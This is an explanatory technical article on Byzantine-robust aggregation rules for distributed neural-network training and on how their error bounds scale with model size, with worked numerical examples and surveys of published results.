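# Byzantine-robust training and model size: why the cost of tolerating faulty workers grows with the number of parameters, and whether large models pay it

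## Distributed training, faulty workers and robust averaging

Byzantine-robust training methods train a machine-learning model on many computers when some of those computers may return wrong results. Large neural networks are trained on many machines at once, and training usually combines the machines' results by averaging them. A single wrong result can move the average by any amount. Since about 2017, researchers have proposed replacements for averaging that limit the damage. For the simplest of these, the proven limit gets looser as the number of parameters grows, which is a concern now that models have billions of them.

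### One step of training

A neural network is a function with d adjustable numbers, called parameters. A loss function measures how badly the network does on a set of examples. The gradient of the loss is a list of d numbers, one for each parameter, that points in the direction that increases the loss fastest. Moving the parameters a little way in the opposite direction lowers the loss. Training repeats this step many thousands of times, each time with a fresh set of examples, called a batch.

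In data parallelism, n workers share the batch. A worker may be one chip, a group of chips or a home computer. *The Life of a Token* (2026) describes how each worker holds a full copy of the model and computes a gradient on its own portion of the data. The workers then combine their gradients and all apply the same update, so the copies stay identical. Splitting the batch does not change the result. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) demonstrates this by cutting a batch into four shards. The average of the four gradients matches the gradient from a single device to within 1.49 × 10⁻⁸, which is rounding error.

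In theoretical papers, a central server usually sends out the current parameters, and each of the n workers sends back a vector of length d. The server averages these vectors and uses the result to update the parameters. Large systems mostly replace the server with an "all-reduce", in which the machines add up the gradients among themselves, but the arithmetic is the same.

Suppose there are three workers and two parameters. Two workers are honest and send (1, 2) and (3, 2). The operator of the third wants the average to be (−100, 50), so he multiplies that target by three and subtracts what the other two sent, which gives (−304, 146). The three vectors then add up to (−300, 150), and their average is (−100, 50). Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proved in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* that the same trick works against every weighted sum whose weights are all nonzero. Throwing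 out absurdly large vectors gives the server only limited protection, because, as Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018) point out in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, a few faulty machines can do significant harm with messages of moderate size, which are hard to detect.

### Byzantine workers

A Byzantine worker may send anything, through a fault or by design, and the server does not know which workers are Byzantine. The name comes from a 1982 paper by Leslie Lamport and colleagues, in which the generals of a Byzantine army must agree on a plan although some of them are traitors. The number of Byzantine workers is f, and their share of the n workers is ε = f/n.

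The usual threat model is nearly as pessimistic as possible. Blanchard and colleagues assume that the Byzantine workers know the aggregation rule, see every honest worker's vector and act together. In *Distributed Statistical Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings*, Chen, Su and Xu (2017) also give them all the training data and the server's random numbers, so averaging a randomly chosen subset of the vectors is no defence. They also let the attacker control a different set of machines in every round. The attacker cannot alter the server or the honest workers' computations. Hardly any real attacker has the powers assumed here, but a guarantee that holds under these assumptions also holds against weaker attackers and accidents, though the guarantee may be much more pessimistic than the results seen in practice.

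The number of Byzantine workers, f, must be less than half the total, n. Suppose two of four workers are Byzantine, and the server receives (1, 1) twice and (−1, −1) twice. Either pair could be the honest one, but the messages are the same, so any rule must return the same output in both cases. In at least one case, that output is √2 or more from the honest mean. If the ones were millions, the error would grow in proportion, even though the two honest workers would still agree perfectly. No rule can therefore bound its error when half the workers are Byzantine. *Fixing by Mixing* (Allouah, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) accordingly assumes f < n/2 throughout, and some rules need a larger honest majority.

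The definition covers several different problems. One is that participants may be hostile, which is a concern when strangers' devices do the computing. Federated learning, in which phones or hospitals train a shared model without handing over their data, is one such setting. So are open projects such as *Agora* (2026), a system for training language models over the internet that anyone may join without permission.

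Inside a company's own data centre, a faulty worker is more likely to be a broken chip than an attacker. *TrainSDC* (2026) defines silent data corruption as a hardware fault that produces an incorrect result without any error signal, and cites an estimate by Google's Gemini team that such events could affect training at its scale every one to two weeks. Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, found that these faults can cause short spikes in the loss and lasting changes to the parameters. The Byzantine model overstates what a broken chip can do, because the chip's errors are not chosen in response to the other workers' gradients or coordinated with other faulty workers.

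In data poisoning, the worker runs the right program on examples that somebody has tampered with, so it sends a true gradient of bad data. El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2022), in *On the Impossible Safety of Large AI Models*, note that every poisoning attack is also a gradient attack, in which the attacker writes the vector directly. They also cite a proof that, under assumptions that include convexity, poisoning can approximately reproduce any gradient attack, even though it seems to leave the attacker less freedom. Convexity holds for linear and logistic regression but generally not for neural networks.

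### Four replacements for the average

A robust aggregation rule replaces the average with something whose output stays near the honest workers' mean whatever the Byzantine workers send.

The server computes the coordinate-wise median separately for each of the d parameters by sorting the n numbers the workers sent for that parameter and taking the middle one.

The trimmed mean also works one parameter at a time. It drops a fixed fraction of the numbers at each end, the largest and the smallest, and averages the rest. The fraction should be at least ε, or Byzantine numbers could remain at one end. González, Guerraoui and colleagues (2025) give a small example in *ByzFL*, a software library for such rules. Three honest workers send (1, 2, 3), (4, 5, 6) and (7, 8, 9), with mean (4, 5, 6), and a Byzantine worker sends that mean with its signs reversed. Dropping one number at each end gives a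 trimmed mean of (2.5, 3.5, 4.5). The plain average would be (2, 2.5, 3), so trimming removes only part of the error.

The geometric median is the point with the smallest sum of distances to the n vectors. Minimizing the sum of squared distances instead gives the plain average. Because the geometric median doesn't square the distances, each vector pulls on the result with equal strength, whether it is at distance ten or one million. Chen and colleagues divide the workers into groups, average within each group, and take the geometric median of the group averages.

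Krum, introduced by Blanchard and colleagues, selects the one of the n vectors with the lowest score. A vector's score is the sum of its squared distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours. If the score included all the vectors, two Byzantine workers could get a bad vector selected. One would send a vector so remote that it drags the centre of the whole set far from the honest vectors, and the other would send that centre, which would then have the lowest score. Krum's guarantee requires n > 2f + 2. A variant, MultiKrum, averages several of the lowest-scoring vectors. Practitioners tend to prefer it, although it was not proved robust until Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*.

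This example shows how the median and Krum behave with two parameters and five workers (n = 5), one of which, worker E, is Byzantine (f = 1). The four honest vectors have mean (3, 3), and each Krum score is the sum of two squared distances. In the loud attack, E sends a vector that makes the plain average point in exactly the opposite direction to the honest mean. In the quiet attack, E sends a vector that looks ordinary.

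| Worker | Vector | Krum score, loud attack | Krum score, quiet attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 1) | 18 | 13 |
| B | (2, 4) | 12 | 3 |
| C | (3, 3) | 10 | 3 |
| D | (6, 4) | 26 | 26 |
| E (Byzantine) | (−27, −27) or (2, 3) | 3,368 | 2 |

Under the loud attack, the plain average is (−3, −3). The median of the first coordinates (−27, 1, 2, 3, 6) is 2 and the median of the second (−27, 1, 3, 4, 4) is 3, so the coordinate-wise median is (2, 3). Krum selects worker C's vector, (3, 3), which happens to equal the honest mean. Under the quiet attack, the median is again (2, 3), but Krum now selects the Byzantine vector. The plain average, (2.8, 3), is closer to the honest mean than either result. Robust rules can be less accurate than plain averaging when the attack is mild or absent.

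### Bias and spread

The bias of a rule is the distance between its output and the mean of the honest workers' vectors. In the loud attack, the average has a bias of about 8.5, the median has a bias of 1, and Krum has none. In the quiet attack, the median and Krum both have a bias of 1. Theorems concern the worst-case bias, which is the largest that any choice of Byzantine vectors can produce.

The quiet attack works only because the honest vectors differ. If workers A to D had all sent (3, 3), both rules would have returned (3, 3) no matter what E sent. The differences make a malicious vector harder to distinguish from an honest one, so a useful bound has to be relative to their size. Some of the variation is noise, which arises because each worker sees different random examples, and it shrinks as the workers process larger batches. The rest comes from lasting differences between the workers'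 data, called heterogeneity, which larger batches do not remove.

The covariance matrix Σ is a d-by-d table that records how much the honest gradients vary in each coordinate and how the coordinates vary together. Its trace, the sum of the diagonal, is the total variance, which equals the average squared distance of an honest vector from the honest mean. Its spectral norm is the variance in the direction in which the vectors spread most. For the four honest vectors above, the trace is 5 and the spectral norm is about 4.3, and the direction of greatest spread runs roughly from A to D.

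The trace of the gradients' covariance matrix can be up to d times its spectral norm, where d is the number of parameters. El-Mhamdi and colleagues consider the case in which every coordinate varies independently with the same variance σ², so the trace is dσ² and the spectral norm is σ². With a billion parameters and a standard deviation of 0.001 per coordinate, an honest gradient typically lies about 32 units from the mean, but differs from it by only about 0.001 along any single direction.

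Whether a bound on a rule's bias grows with d can therefore depend on whether the bias is measured against the trace or the spectral norm. Allouah and colleagues compare the squared bias with the trace, and their bound for the coordinate-wise median does not contain d. Choudhary, Kolluri and Saxena (2023), in *Attacking Byzantine Robust Aggregation in High Dimensions*, compare the bias with the square root of the spectral norm, and a factor of √d appears for the same rule.

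### The scaling argument

Dimension was a concern from the start. Blanchard and colleagues proved their guarantee for Krum on the condition that the noise per parameter, multiplied by √d (where d is the number of parameters) and by a factor that depends on n and f, is smaller than the length of the true gradient. A year later, *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* (2018) argued that proofs of convergence are not enough in high dimension, since the attacker's margin for poisoning grows at least as fast as √d. The worst-case bias of the simple rules grows with √d times the widest spread of the honest gradients. For a model with a billion parameters, √d is about 32,000, so a bound that keeps the attacker close to the honest mean in a small model could allow an error that swamps the gradient in a large one. Choudhary and colleagues call the bound "vacuously large" for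 modern systems. Larger batches reduce the noise, but only with the square root of their size, so cancelling a factor of √d takes a batch d times as large. Some rules avoid the factor, but the computing time of the standard ones grows with the cube of d. This reasoning implies that large models must lose accuracy, use an enormous amount of computation or go without protection.

This argument combines several drawbacks of robust averaging that need not grow at the same rate, or at all. One is error, the bias that remains after aggregation. Another is the number of workers a rule needs before its guarantee applies; Krum requires more than 2f + 2, whatever the value of d. The batch size needed to reduce the noise enough depends on how noisy real gradients are relative to their length, which has to be measured. Computing time differs greatly between rules, and a coordinate-wise median, for example,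 takes time roughly proportional to nd. An average needs memory only for a running sum, while a server that compares whole vectors in the straightforward way has to store n of them, each of length d. Communication can also change, because an all-reduce sums the gradients as they travel through the network, but a rule that looks for outliers needs the individual gradients before they are summed.

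## Why the error of simple robust rules grows with the square root of the dimension

If the noise in each of d coordinates has standard deviation σ, the total variance is dσ², so an honest worker's gradient lies about σ√d from the true one, even though each coordinate is off by only about σ. The bias of a simple robust rule grows with √d for the same reason.

### A small push in every coordinate

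Suppose ten of 100 workers are Byzantine (n = 100, f = 10). In each coordinate, the honest workers' values are normally distributed around the true value with standard deviation σ, independently of the other coordinates. The server takes the coordinate-wise median, and the Byzantine workers send a very large positive number in every coordinate.

In each coordinate, the Byzantine numbers occupy the top ten places of the sorted list, so the median of the whole list lies above the median of the honest values. About 50 of the 90 honest values, or 55.6%, lie below the overall median. In a normal distribution, the point with 55.6% of the values below it is 0.14 standard deviations above the centre, so the attacker has moved the median by about 0.14σ. Sending larger numbers would not move the median further, because they would fill the same ten places.

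An error of 0.14σ in one coordinate is much smaller than a single honest worker's noise there. But the attacker causes this error in all d coordinates at once, which gives a total bias of 0.14σ√d. That is about 140σ for a million parameters, 4,400σ for a billion and 140,000σ for a trillion.

The trimmed mean does slightly worse against this attack. Dropping ten numbers at each end removes all the Byzantine numbers, but it also removes the ten lowest honest ones. The average of the remaining 80 is about 0.21σ too high.

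For the geometric median, the ten Byzantine workers all send the same remote vector. Every vector pulls the output toward itself with one unit of force, whatever its distance, so the Byzantine vectors together pull with ten units. At the honest mean, the pulls of the 90 honest vectors cancel, so the output moves away until they pull back with an average of one ninth of a unit each. Since the honest vectors are about σ√d from their mean, this happens after the output has moved about a ninth of that distance, or 0.11σ√d.

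| Error | Multiple of σ√d | d = 10⁶ | d = 10⁹ | d = 10¹² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise of one honest gradient | 1 | 1,000σ | 32,000σ | 1,000,000σ |
| Bias of the trimmed mean | 0.21 | 210σ | 6,700σ | 210,000σ |
| Bias of the coordinate-wise median | 0.14 | 140σ | 4,400σ | 140,000σ |
| Bias of the geometric median | 0.11 | 110σ | 3,500σ | 110,000σ |
| Sampling error of the honest average | 0.105 | 105σ | 3,300σ | 105,000σ |

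These growth rates are well known in statistics. For Gaussian data with σ = 1, both medians can err by an amount of order ε√d, even with unlimited samples (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2019, *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*). Heavier-tailed noise increases the error because the attacker can imitate rare but legitimate large values. If one assumes only that the variance in the widest direction is at most σ², the worst-case error of the two medians and the trimmed mean is at least of order σ√(εd), according to results cited by Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022) in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates*. This bound grows with √ε rather than ε, and √ε is about three times as large as ε when a tenth of the workers are Byzantine.

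### The honest average has the same problem

The last row of the table shows the error that would remain if someone could identify the ten Byzantine workers and average only the other 90 gradients, a comparison the scaling argument usually leaves out. Averaging would reduce the noise in each coordinate from σ to σ/√90, or 0.105σ. The average would therefore still lie about 0.105σ√d from the true gradient, which is about 3,300σ for a model with a billion parameters.

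The bias of the median is therefore about 1.3 times the sampling error of the honest average, whether the model has a million parameters or a trillion. The median also fluctuates at random, by about 0.13σ per coordinate. Combining this with the bias gives a total error of about 0.19σ√d, which is 1.8 times that of the honest average. Most of the growth in the table comes from the noise, which is also present in ordinary training.

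The ratio grows with the number of workers. With 10,000 workers and the same Byzantine share, the sampling error of the honest average falls by a factor of ten, but the median's bias stays at 0.14σ√d, so the ratio is about 13. The ratio also grows when a fixed batch is split among more workers. Each worker then processes fewer examples, so σ rises and the median's bias rises with it, while the error of the honest average stays the same.

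### Why bias does more harm than noise

An attacker can choose the direction of the bias, whereas random noise is spread over all directions and hardly any of it lies along the true gradient. In the example, the honest average's error along that direction is about 0.1σ for any d. The attacker can send a huge negative number wherever the true gradient is positive and a huge positive number wherever it is negative. If the gradient's entries are all of similar size, the entire bias of 0.14σ√d then points against the gradient. With a billion parameters and σ = 0.001, the bias has length 4.4, and it reverses the average direction of the step whenever the true gradient is shorter than that.

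The bias also persists from step to step. Over 10,000 steps of equal size, independent random errors partly cancel, so their sum is only about 100 times as long as a single error, while a constant bias adds up to 10,000 times its length in one step. Smaller steps let the noise average out over more batches, but they don't change the ratio of the bias to the true gradient.

*Defending Against Saddle Point Attack in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2018) shows how this error limits training. It supposes that at each step an algorithm receives a vector within a distance Δ of the true gradient, which an attacker may choose. No algorithm can then guarantee to reach a point where the true gradient is shorter than Δ/2, because wherever it is shorter than Δ, the attacker can cancel it and leave the algorithm with a zero vector, which gives no direction to move in.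 The problem is worse near a saddle point, where the loss is flat but still falls in some direction. The true gradient is small there, so a small bias is enough to create what looks like a minimum. The paper's method adds random perturbations to escape these false minima, and reaches a point where the gradient has length about Δ.

Chen and colleagues found a similar floor for strongly convex losses, which are bowl-shaped and have a single minimum. The distance to the best parameters shrinks by a constant factor at each step until it reaches a level proportional to the part of the gradient error that doesn't vanish near the minimum.

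The difference between noise and bias can also help the defender. The method in *Byzantine Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2018) compares workers using quantities averaged across steps, rather than only within one step. An honest worker's noise largely cancels over time, while a worker that pushes in the same direction at every step becomes easier to spot. The method relies on the attacker controlling the same workers throughout, whereas the threat model of Chen and colleagues allows the set to change every round.

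### Krum and the variance-to-norm condition

How much a bias matters depends on the length of the true gradient. Many proofs of robustness therefore rely on what Guerraoui, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD*, call the variance-to-norm condition. It requires

κ² × (total variance of an honest gradient) < (length of the true gradient)²,

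where κ is a constant that depends on the rule, on n and on f. With variance σ² in every coordinate, this becomes κσ√d < ‖g‖, where ‖g‖ is the length of the true gradient g. It is the condition in Krum's guarantee, for which Blanchard and colleagues give the constant as

κ = √( 2 × ( n − f + [f(n − f − 2) + f²(n − f − 1)] / (n − 2f − 2) ) ).

With n = 100 and f = 10, the fraction is 9,780/78, or about 125. Adding 90 and doubling gives about 431, whose square root is 20.8. The true gradient must therefore be more than 20.8 times as long as the typical noise of one worker.

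The proof places Krum's expected output inside a ball of radius κσ√d around the true gradient. The condition requires this radius to be smaller than the gradient's length, so the ball does not contain zero and every vector in it makes an angle of less than 90° with the gradient. If the gradient is twice as long as the radius, the angle is at most 30°. If the ball contains zero, the proof cannot rule out an average step that increases the loss.

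For a billion parameters and σ = 0.001, the gradient would have to be more than about 660 units long. In terms of batch size, each worker would need a batch about 431 times as large as the one at which noise and gradient have equal length.

The constants differ greatly between rules. Guerraoui and colleagues list √(n − f) for the coordinate-wise median, which is about 9.5 here. Minimum-diameter averaging finds the n − f vectors that lie closest together and averages them. Its constant is √8 × f/(n − f), or 0.31, but a direct search for the best 90 of 100 vectors has to consider about 17 trillion subsets.

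Guerraoui and colleagues stress that the condition is sufficient but not necessary, so training can succeed even when it is not met. They add that researchers use it mainly because they lack a necessary condition. The median's constant of 9.5, for example, is far larger than the bias of 0.14σ√d in the Gaussian example, partly because the constant must hold for every noise distribution with the same variance.

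The condition also eventually fails in most training runs, because the true gradient shrinks to zero near a minimum while the noise from random batches usually does not. Guerraoui and colleagues therefore require the condition only where the gradient's length is above some threshold, and prove that training reaches a point where the length is down to about that threshold. They needed this weaker condition because they study workers that add Gaussian noise to their gradients to protect the privacy of their data. This noise has the same variance in every coordinate, so its total variance grows in proportion to d.

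### A large error in a single coordinate

The median spreads its bias over all coordinates, whereas Krum lets an attacker put it all in one, as El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault argued in *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium*. Krum compares whole vectors by distance, and in high dimension ordinary noise puts even honest vectors far apart, so Krum can select a vector with one extreme coordinate.

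In the Gaussian example, two honest vectors each carry their own noise, so the squared distance between them is about 2dσ². Suppose a Byzantine worker has a good estimate of the true gradient and sends it with one coordinate changed by x. Its squared distance to an honest vector is about dσ² + x². If x is less than σ√d, the Byzantine vector is closer to the honest vectors than they are to one another, and Krum selects it. If all ten Byzantine workers send the same vector, they are also neighbours of one another at distance zero, and x can rise to about 1.1σ√d. With a billion parameters, the attacker can move one parameter's gradient by about 35,000σ, although honest values in that coordinate rarely differ from the true value by more than 3σ.

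This example also shows that Krum's error can be far smaller than the constant in its bound suggests. Krum's output here is at most about 1.1σ√d from the true gradient, while the bound is 20.8σ√d.

Such an attack may succeed even when a theorem guarantees that training converges. Convergence in these theorems means that the gradient becomes small, and the loss of a neural network has many flat places, some of which correspond to useless models. An attacker may steer training towards one of those by repeatedly moving a few parameters a long way. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault report that a simple attack of this kind was highly effective on the image collections MNIST and CIFAR-10. Their networks had roughly 80,000 and one million parameters, so √d was about 280 and 1,000.

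Their remedy, Bulyan, adds a coordinate-wise step to a rule such as Krum. In the version Guerraoui and colleagues describe, the server first uses Krum repeatedly to choose n − 2f − 2 vectors. Then, in each coordinate, it averages the n − 4f − 2 values closest to the median of the chosen vectors. A vector with one extreme coordinate may pass the first stage, but the second stage discards the extreme value. With 100 workers, ten of them Byzantine, the first stage chooses 78 vectors and the second averages 58 values in each coordinate.

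Bulyan requires a larger honest majority than Krum or the median, though none of the three requirements depends on d. At least one value must remain in Bulyan's second stage, so n must be at least 4f + 3. To tolerate ten Byzantine workers, Bulyan needs 43 workers in total, compared with 23 for Krum and 21 for the median. A group of 100 workers can tolerate 24 Byzantine members under Bulyan and 48 under Krum.

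Bulyan prevents an attacker from concentrating the error in one parameter, but its guarantee still allows a total error that grows with √d. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault prove that it limits how far an attacker can shift each coordinate to order 1/√d times the standard deviation of the whole gradient vector. That standard deviation is σ√d when each coordinate has noise σ. The limit per coordinate is therefore of order σ, and over d coordinates the shifts can add up to σ√d. Bulyan's variance-to-norm constant is also the same as Krum's.

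### Where the dimension enters the published error rates

Several early papers give rates for how the final error depends on the amount of data and the number of Byzantine workers, but the dependence on dimension is sometimes hard to see in these rates.

Chen and colleagues take the geometric median of group averages. With N training examples in total and f Byzantine workers, their error is of order √(df/N), compared with √(d/N) when no worker is faulty. Ten Byzantine workers therefore multiply the error by about 3.2, whatever the size of the model. The proof uses the fact that if a share 1 − α of the vectors lies within a distance r of some point, the geometric median lies within 2(1 − α)/(1 − 2α) times r of that point. For α = 0.1, this factor is 2.25. The dimension affects this bound only through r, the noise of a group average.

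The theorem also requires more than 2f groups, each with a number of examples of order d log(N/k), where k is the number of groups. For a billion parameters and ten Byzantine workers, that means more than 20 groups with billions of examples each. A large amount of data would be needed even without faults, because the fault-free error √(d/N) is also large unless N is well above d.

Averaging in groups also has a drawback, because one Byzantine worker spoils a whole group. If the 100 workers form 25 groups of four, each honest group has half the noise of a single worker, but ten Byzantine workers can spoil ten groups. If they do, balancing the pulls as before shows that the bias of the geometric median rises from 0.11σ√d to about 0.45σ√d.

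Yin and colleagues analysed the coordinate-wise median and the trimmed mean. With n workers holding b examples each, their summary gives the trimmed mean an error rate of ε/√b + 1/√(nb). Here 1/√b represents the noise of one worker, ε the influence of the Byzantine share and 1/√n the benefit of averaging. The median has an additional term, 1/b. They state that this summary leaves out the dimension d. In their full theorem for the median, the error depends on d partly through a factor V, which bounds the standard deviation of the whole gradient vector and is of order √d in their linear regression example. Zhu and colleagues note that V is also of order √d with Gaussian noise.

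In their later paper on saddle points, Yin and colleagues include the dimension d explicitly in their error rates. The rate is ε√d/√b + d/√(nb) + √d/b for the median and εd/√b + d/√(nb) for the trimmed mean. Some of these terms grow with d, much faster than the √d in the Gaussian example, where the trimmed mean had a bias of 0.21σ√d and the median had a random fluctuation of 0.13σ√d. As in that example, the Byzantine term that Zhu and colleagues give for the trimmed mean grows with √d instead of d.

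The theorems give stronger growth because they cover a harder case, in which each worker uses the same b examples at every step and an attacker who knows all the data could steer the parameters towards values where those examples happen to be misleading. The proof therefore has to bound the error at every possible parameter vector simultaneously. This requires bounding the error on a grid whose number of points grows exponentially with d, which adds another factor of about √d to the sampling term.

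For the median, the same step requires a very large number of workers, n. Yin and colleagues assume that ε plus the square root of d log(…)/(n(1 − ε)), plus a term for skewed noise, is less than one half. So n must exceed 4d times the logarithm. A model with a billion parameters would need more than four billion workers.

The proof requires this, but the median can limit an attack at a single step without it. In the Gaussian example, 100 workers keep the shift at 0.14σ per coordinate for any d. Yin and colleagues also analyse a method in which each worker trains separately on its own data and the server takes the median of the finished parameters once. There, d enters the corresponding condition only through its logarithm, so a thousand workers can satisfy that part of it for a billion parameters. The result applies only to convex quadratic losses, but it shows that the requirement for billions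 of workers comes from reusing the data over many steps.

### Does Phocas escape the curse of dimensionality?

The "curse of dimensionality" is a general name for problems that become much harder as the number of dimensions grows. Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2018), in *Phocas*, argue that rules such as Krum suffer from it because they rely on distances between whole vectors, and that their own rules are "not affected". For each parameter, the Phocas rule computes the trimmed mean and then averages the n − f values closest to it, which recovers honest values that trimming discarded.

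They prove that the expected squared distance between the output and the true gradient is at most

[ 4 + 12(f + 1)(n − f)/(n − 2f)² ] × V,

if the server trims f numbers at each end. There is no d in the bracket. But V here is the total variance of an honest gradient, or dσ² in the Gaussian example. With n = 100 and f = 10, the bracket is about 5.9, and the bound on the distance is 2.4σ√d. The corresponding bound for the ordinary trimmed mean is lower, at 0.56σ√d.

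The actual error of Phocas, and not just its bound, can grow with √d. Under the loud attack from the start of this section, Phocas returns exactly the honest average, because the enormous numbers are far from the trimmed mean and the second step drops them. But an attacker could instead send numbers only about 1.8σ above the true value in every coordinate. These are just close enough to the trimmed mean for Phocas to keep them, and they displace ten honest values, mostly on the low side. The output is then about 0.27σ too high in each coordinate, for a total bias of 0.27σ√d, roughly twice the worst result for the median.

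The experiments in *Phocas* did not include an attack of this sort. In the two tests with entirely Byzantine workers, six of 20 workers sent either random vectors with a standard deviation of 200 or the sum of all the honest gradients, reversed and multiplied by 10²⁰. Phocas performed about as well as training without faults, while the trimmed mean reached poor solutions under the second attack. Phocas therefore handled these crude faults well, but the tests give little evidence of how it would handle an attacker who stays close to the honest values.

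Phocas does avoid a different problem of high dimension. Xie and colleagues also consider errors that corrupt individual numbers in transit, which may affect different workers in different coordinates. If one number in a million is wrong, a gradient with a billion coordinates contains about a thousand errors. Practically every worker's vector is then partly corrupted, so Krum has no clean vector to choose. A coordinate-wise rule such as Phocas still receives mostly correct numbers for each parameter. When Xie and colleagues flipped bits in one of the 20 numbers in each of the first 1,000 coordinates, only Phocas and the trimmed mean withstood the errors.

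## What no aggregation rule can avoid

A better rule might avoid the errors of the median or Krum, but some results apply to every possible rule. In *On the Impossible Safety of Large AI Models* (2022, revised 2023), El-Mhamdi and colleagues use such results to argue that large models cannot be both highly accurate and secure. Their central theorem is sound, but it limits how well a server can handle disagreement among honest participants, and the number of parameters does not appear in it.

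### The case against secure large models

The argument starts with the training data. El-Mhamdi and colleagues estimate that the English Wikipedia contains about 4 billion words and all books about 10¹³, while a billion people typing 300 words a day would produce about 10¹⁵ words in a decade. Developers who want the most accurate model therefore use text that nobody has checked. Half of the training data for Google's Pathways Language Model was social media conversations, and only 13% was books. Some unchecked text comes from malicious people or fake accounts.

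The most accurate models also have enough parameters to memorize much of their data, and the largest the paper mentions had 10¹⁴ parameters. Finally, honest users differ in what they write. One would complete a sentence about the greatest tennis player of all time with "Roger Federer", another with "Serena Williams". An unusual contribution may therefore be honest, which makes malicious ones harder to identify. Some of this variation arises only because each user supplies few examples, but El-Mhamdi and colleagues call the rest fundamental because it would remain however much each user wrote.

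A limit on secure mean estimation is also a limit on secure training, because estimating a mean is a special case of training. Suppose each user holds one vector, and the loss is the sum of the squared distances from the parameters to these vectors. The loss is lowest when the parameters equal the mean of the vectors. An algorithm that could securely train any model could therefore securely estimate any mean.

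El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2020), in *Collaborative Learning in the Jungle*, proved the link in both directions. They turn any method of approximate averaging that withstands Byzantine participants into a learning algorithm with the same error constant, and any such learning algorithm into a method of averaging. The conversion from learning to averaging uses this same squared-distance loss, so it proves that some learning problems are as hard as mean estimation, but not that language modelling is one of them. With the squared-distance loss, the gradients of two users differ by the same amount wherever the parameters are, so training never reduces the disagreement, whereas it might in a neural network.

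### A proof with two clusters

Suppose n users each send a vector of length at most Δ, and f of them are malicious. According to Theorem 2 of *Impossible Safety*, no rule can guarantee that the squared distance between its output and the honest mean is at most

f²Δ² / (2(n − f)²).

The proof needs only two clusters of identical vectors. Suppose ten of 100 users are malicious. Ninety users send the same vector of length Δ, and the other ten send its opposite, so the vectors lie at −Δ and +Δ on a line. If the ten users at +Δ are the malicious ones, the honest mean is −Δ. But the malicious users could instead be ten of the 90, sending the same vector as the honest users in that group. Then 80 honest users are at −Δ and ten are at +Δ, and their mean is about −0.78Δ.

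The server receives the same 100 vectors in both cases, so it must return the same output. The two possible means are 0.22Δ apart, so any output is at least 0.11Δ from one of them. In general, the means are 2fΔ/(n − f) apart, so the error is at least fΔ/(n − f) in one of the cases. The square of this bound is twice the figure in the theorem.

In an example from El-Mhamdi and colleagues, one user in a thousand is malicious and the model has 10¹² parameters, so no aggregation rule can guarantee a squared error below about 10⁶. They consider one in a thousand very optimistic, since Facebook removed 6 billion fake accounts in 2019.

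### Where the trillion parameters come in

A squared error of 10⁶ is an error of 1,000. The example assumes that Δ equals √d, so the users' vectors can be a million units long, and the error is about 0.1% of that length. The percentage is the same for smaller models.

| Parameters (d) | Longest vector (Δ = √d) | Unavoidable error | Unavoidable squared error | Error relative to Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
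| 1 | 1 | 0.001 | 0.000001 | 0.1% |
| 10⁶ | 1,000 | 1 | 1 | 0.1% |
| 10⁹ | 32,000 | 32 | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 10¹² | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.1% |

The proof puts all the vectors on one line, so it also works for a single parameter. If the line makes the same angle with every coordinate axis, every user sends either 1 or −1 for each parameter, and the unavoidable error is 0.001 per parameter.

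Sampling can cause a much larger error. Suppose the thousand users are a random sample from a population whose vectors have length Δ and average close to zero. The mean of the 999 honest users then typically lies about 0.032Δ from the population mean, which is 32 times the unavoidable error from the one malicious user. With a million users, a thousand of them malicious, the two errors are about equal. If the malicious fraction stays the same, malicious users cause the larger error only when there are more than about a million users.

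The growth of Δ with √d is an assumption. El-Mhamdi and colleagues say in a passage on privacy that it can be expected in high dimension, but they do not derive it. The assumption holds if the entries of a gradient keep the same typical size as models grow, but fails if they shrink in proportion to 1/√d, because the gradient's length then stays constant. Only measurements on real networks can show which case is closer to the truth.

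Even if Δ grows with √d, this makes large models harder to protect only if the norm of the honest mean grows more slowly than Δ. If both grow at the same rate, the error remains the same fraction of the gradient and can turn the update by the same angle as in a small model.

The server can also limit Δ directly by clipping, which shortens any vector longer than a fixed length C to length C. Each malicious vector then lies at most 2C from the honest mean, so f of them can move the plain average of n vectors by at most 2fC/n. If one user in a thousand is malicious, that is 0.002C, while no rule can guarantee an error below about 0.001C. Averaging clipped vectors therefore comes within a factor of about two of the best possible guarantee, for any number of parameters.

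Clipping also shortens large honest vectors, so the mean of the clipped vectors may differ from the mean of the originals. The guarantee bounds the error relative to C, but the honest mean may be much shorter than C. If its length is 0.01C, an error of 0.002C is a fifth of that length. The server must also clip each vector before averaging, because clipping only the average limits the length of the step but still lets a malicious user choose its direction.

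*The poison of dimensionality* (Hoang, 2024) identifies a setting in which the dimension itself matters: linear and logistic regression trained on H honest and P poisoned examples. If the model has at least 169H²/P² parameters, the attacker can make it learn anything, even when training uses the geometric median or a clipped mean. The threshold is about 14,000 parameters if a tenth of the examples are poisoned and about 170 million if one in a thousand is. The proof assumes that the honest examples have random features with no preferred direction, which may not hold for real data.

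### Error relative to honest disagreement

The length limit Δ is a crude yardstick, because honest vectors may lie much closer together than it allows. In *Fixing by Mixing*, Allouah and colleagues instead compare the bias with the actual spread of the honest vectors. They call a rule (f, κ)-robust if, for any n vectors and any choice of n − f of them as the honest ones,

(distance from the output to the honest mean)² ≤ κ × (average squared distance of the honest vectors from their mean).

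The average on the right is the total variance, which is the trace of Σ. This κ differs from the κ in the variance-to-norm condition. It applies to squared distances, so a value of 0.25 means the bias is at most half the typical distance of an honest vector from the mean.

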